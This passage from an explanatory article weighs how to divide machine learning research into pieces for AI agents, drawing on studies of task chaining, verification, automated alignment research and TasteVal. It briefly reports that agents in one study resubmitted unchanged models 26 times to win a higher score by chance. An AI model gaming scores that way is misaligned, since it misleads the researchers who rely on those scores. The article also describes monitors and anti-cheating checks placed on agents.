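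By contrast, *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) found that dividing tasks helped agents operate a phone. Removing the division lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points on one set of tasks, but made no significant difference on short tasks confined to one screen. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) suggests a reason for the mixed results. In its experiments, extra agents tended to help when the parts of a task depended little on each other, while a single agent was often better when the parts were tightly connected.

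These studies measure how often agents succeed, not how much human time they save. They also mostly divide work among several agents, but a researcher can give all four pieces of the pipeline to the same agent, one after another. That agent may remember the earlier interfaces but may also repeat its earlier mistakes.

### Leaving adjacent steps together

Checking every piece can take longer than letting an agent do several steps and checking only the last. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice. In the model, a worker can do each step by hand or spend time prompting an AI system and checking its output, repeating the attempt until it succeeds. The worker can also combine adjacent steps into a "chain" and check only the final output.

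Let t be the time a person spends on one attempt at the last step of the chain, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the chances that the AI gets each step right. If failures are independent, the expected human time for the chain is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, with times in arbitrary units.

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, including checking | Chance of success | Expected time with AI |
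|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

Taken separately, the first two steps are quicker by hand and the third is quicker with AI, for a total of 35.4 units of human time. Having AI do all three in a chain takes 15.6 units. The chain succeeds 26% of the time, but each attempt takes four units, and nobody has to do or check the time-consuming first step.

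The order of the steps also matters, because only adjacent steps can share a check. In another of their examples, two steps suit AI fairly well and two don't. If the two kinds alternate, doing everything by hand gives the lowest total, 28 units. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, chaining them reduces the total to about 24.

The savings depend on being able to judge the whole chain from its final output. In the three-step example, the chain stops being worthwhile if prompting and checking each attempt takes more than about 9 units instead of 4. A machine learning experiment could easily exceed that limit, because a results table may not show that an earlier step used the wrong data.

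The model also assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. If the worker tries the chain once and does everything by hand after a failure, the expected time with chaining rises to 33 units. The separate approach takes an expected 35.8 units under the same rule, so chaining saves less than 3 units instead of nearly 20.

The same assumption can reverse the result for the 16-hour pipeline. If the researcher specifies the whole pipeline once and lets the agent retry until it succeeds, it takes 1 + 2/0.4 = 6 hours of human time. The four pieces take 4 × (0.75 + 0.5/0.85) + 1, or about 6.4 hours. Handing over the whole pipeline is slightly better when failures are random, but dividing it is better when the agent would keep failing for the same reason, such as a missing instruction.

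Demirer and colleagues also consider where one worker should hand over to another. Some points in a project are "natural seams", such as a finished design that someone can describe in a few sentences. Handing over mid-task takes longer because the next person has to reconstruct the context. For example, a professor wipes the board during a lecture, even though a cheaper worker could do it, because finding and briefing someone would take longer than wiping it. The pipeline has a natural seam after text extraction because the output is a collection of documents.

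Some evidence suggests that people already use AI for chains of consecutive tasks. Demirer and colleagues combined lists of the tasks in US occupations with records of what people use Claude for. The tasks people gave to AI occurred in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, which is longer than the runs in randomly shuffled lists. They used a language model to estimate the order of the tasks, but a smaller effect also appeared in business processes whose order practitioners had recorded. These results are correlations, and such short runs don't show that long chains work well.

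### Dividing until each result can be checked

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, recommends nearly the opposite. It proposes "contract-first decomposition", in which a requester delegates a task only if the result can be verified precisely. If verification would be too subjective, expensive or complex, the requester keeps dividing the task until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. Some pieces may go to people instead of agents.

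For a data pipeline, the instruction "produce good training data" is too vague to verify. "Remove junk" is narrower but still partly a matter of taste. A researcher could divide junk removal into removing pages with fewer than 50 words, removing pages in the wrong language, and rating the remaining pages for quality. A program can check the first two steps, but the third may need a person to read a sample.

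Tomašev and colleagues recognize that negotiating, specifying and verifying a small, routine task can take more effort than the task is worth, so they expect requesters to do such tasks directly. Their paper proposes a framework and doesn't test whether it saves time.

Whether to add a check between two steps depends on what the final check would miss. Let x be the chance of an error in the earlier step, u the chance that the final check misses it, and L the human time a missed error eventually costs. If the extra check always catches the error, it is worthwhile on these grounds when it takes less than

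x × u × L.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the duplicate remover is faulty, and an undetected fault would waste 80 hours of later research. If the final check would miss half of such faults, checking the duplicate remover separately would save two hours on average, which justifies a 30-minute check. If the final check would miss only 2% of them, a separate check would save about five minutes, so it is better to leave the steps together.

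Dividing a task doesn't always make the work verifiable, though. A researcher can confirm that each stage of the pipeline follows its instructions without learning whether the resulting data trains a better model. To find that out, the researcher has to train a model on the combined output and decide what "better" means.

### Ten problems with ready-made measures

Agents can do a great deal once someone has defined what counts as success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten alignment failures, which are unwanted behaviours such as deceiving users, agreeing with their mistakes or inventing facts. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to improve a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score, repeating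 this cycle for up to 48 hours.

The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method was invalid if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

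Much of the specification work was done before the agents started. Other research teams had built most of the benchmarks, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for harmful requests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark to confirm that the answers were right and that the test provoked the intended behaviour. With four to six benchmarks per failure, that is 2,000 to 3,000 items, or 33 to 50 hours of reading at a minute each. They also chose suitable models, set up checks against cheating, and wrote briefings that defined each failure and hinted at what would improve each score.

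The paper doesn't report how long all this preparation took, but reusing it kept the time per attempt low. Even 200 hours would come to about 7.5 minutes for each of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. That excludes the time other teams spent building the benchmarks. A researcher whose problem has no benchmark would also have to spend time building one.

Suggesting a method helped less than defining success. In 30 further runs, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the agents a human-written idea to start from, and these runs did no better than 30 runs without one. For a problem like this, requesters should probably spend their time defining the measure of success and leave the method to the agents.

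A precise measure can still miss what the requester wants. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. The check on general abilities also missed some damage, because its samples were too small to reject a drop unless it exceeded about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. In 26 of the 1,601 attempts, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

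### Letting AI write the specifications

An AI system can also divide the task. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a system for which a person writes only one long request. The system turns it into an ordered list of smaller tasks, keeps the original request as the overall goal, and combines the results at the end.

If an AI planner drafted the four specifications for the pipeline and the researcher spent 15 minutes reading each, the expected time would fall from 8.4 hours to 6.4. This assumes the drafts are as good as the researcher's own. If the AI's drafts lowered each piece's chance of success from 85% to below about 73%, the saving would disappear.

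Planners can also divide a task into too many pieces. *Spine-Branch Coordination for Multi-agent Computer Use* (2026) compared a planner-led team with a single agent on 65 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, the test of operating computer software. The single agent earned more partial credit. The planner had created separate branches for trivial tasks, and coordinating those branches took more effort than doing the tasks.

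*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tests whether AI can specify machine learning experiments. Its eight tasks are open-ended research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The AI being tested, called the Researcher, designs experiments and interprets the results but can't write code. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs each experiment and reports back. The coding agent's instructions forbid it from filling in important missing details, and a separate monitor rejects any description that would force the agent to make research decisions.

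One sample description specifies a baseline that gives nine languages equal shares of the training data. In about 150 words, it sets out which documents to take, what to do when a language has too few, how to shuffle the documents and what to report. Typing it would take about nine minutes at the pace of the participants in Petridis et al.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models and recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding agent. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of GPU time, and the best expert attempt on each task was the standard for comparison. The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach a comparable score, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

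The best model also wrote descriptions that the monitor accepted more often.

| Per attempt | Best human experts | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments proposed | 48.8 | 23.6 |
| Descriptions rejected | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Share rejected | 12% | 2% |

Of the human descriptions that were rejected, 75% were rejected for leaving out too much. But the experts learned quickly, and their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU hours than in the first ten. They also had little reason to perfect their descriptions, because rejected ones used no GPU time. The monitor was a Claude model, which may have made it easier for Claude to satisfy, although it agreed with the researchers' judgement in all 30 cases they checked.

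These results show that AI can turn a research problem into experiments precise enough for another agent to run, but not that it can write the original problem. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each task took an average of 30 hours to design and implement, and every task came with data, rules and a fast, reliable score. The 150-word description could be short because the task instructions already explained nearly everything else.

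To test how much the score mattered, the researchers hid the scoring method in four of the tasks. The compute efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the score visible. Still, both drops are what one would expect if a clear measure provides much of the information a system needs from a specification.

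Separating the Researcher from the coding agent did not clearly improve results. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 with the work divided and 0.80 when it did everything alone, a difference well within the noise. Model usage cost $190 per attempt for the divided version, including its monitors, and $101 for the single agent. The division made it possible to measure how well a model designs experiments, but a team that only wanted good results could have used the single agent for less money.

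Models also left out steps a careful researcher would include. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, so if it specified the warmup comparison, it might describe every setting precisely and still mistake a lucky run for a real effect.

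### Which machine learning work divides well

Data pipelines usually divide well because each stage has an output that the next stage can read and a person can test. The researcher can define the document format once and reuse it in every specification. Quality filters are an exception because their effect may be visible only after training.

Sweeps over settings are easier still, because the runs share one specification and don't have to fit together. A program can restart any that fail and collect the results.

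Optimizing a fixed metric also works well, since a program can score every attempt. However, agents benefit from sharing their results. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner stopped their five agents from reading each other's results on one problem, the agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement, down from 23.3%. Each condition had only one run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The same experiment can be divided well or badly. A researcher could hand over the warmup comparison as six separate runs, one for each combination of warmup length and peak learning rate. Alternatively, one agent could find the best learning rate and another could then find the best warmup length at that rate. But on Topollai and Choromanska's figures, an agent that tuned the rate with a short warmup would choose 0.0005, the only one of the three rates at which a long warmup does harm. The team would then get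 the wrong answer even if both specifications were precise and both agents followed them correctly.

Investigations like the one into the loss spike are hard to divide in advance because each result determines the next experiment. The researcher can specify one run at a time, or let a single agent choose the runs within a budget. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends specifying limits instead of outcomes for exploratory work. A researcher could state the compute limit, what evidence would establish a cause, and which decisions need approval.

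New methods are similarly hard to divide. An optimizer's update rule, learning rate and numerical precision can all affect one another, so an agent can't perfect each one separately. Once the researcher has settled on the method, it is much easier to hand over the surrounding work, including baseline runs, plots and tests on other models.

Dividing a task helps least when nobody can reliably judge the pieces. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much AI safety research consists of such "fuzzy" tasks, and that people and agents could miss the same systematic errors. For example, a researcher might ask an agent whether a set of tests covers every dangerous way a model could behave. The researcher could divide the question by type of danger and check each answer, but the list of types might be incomplete.
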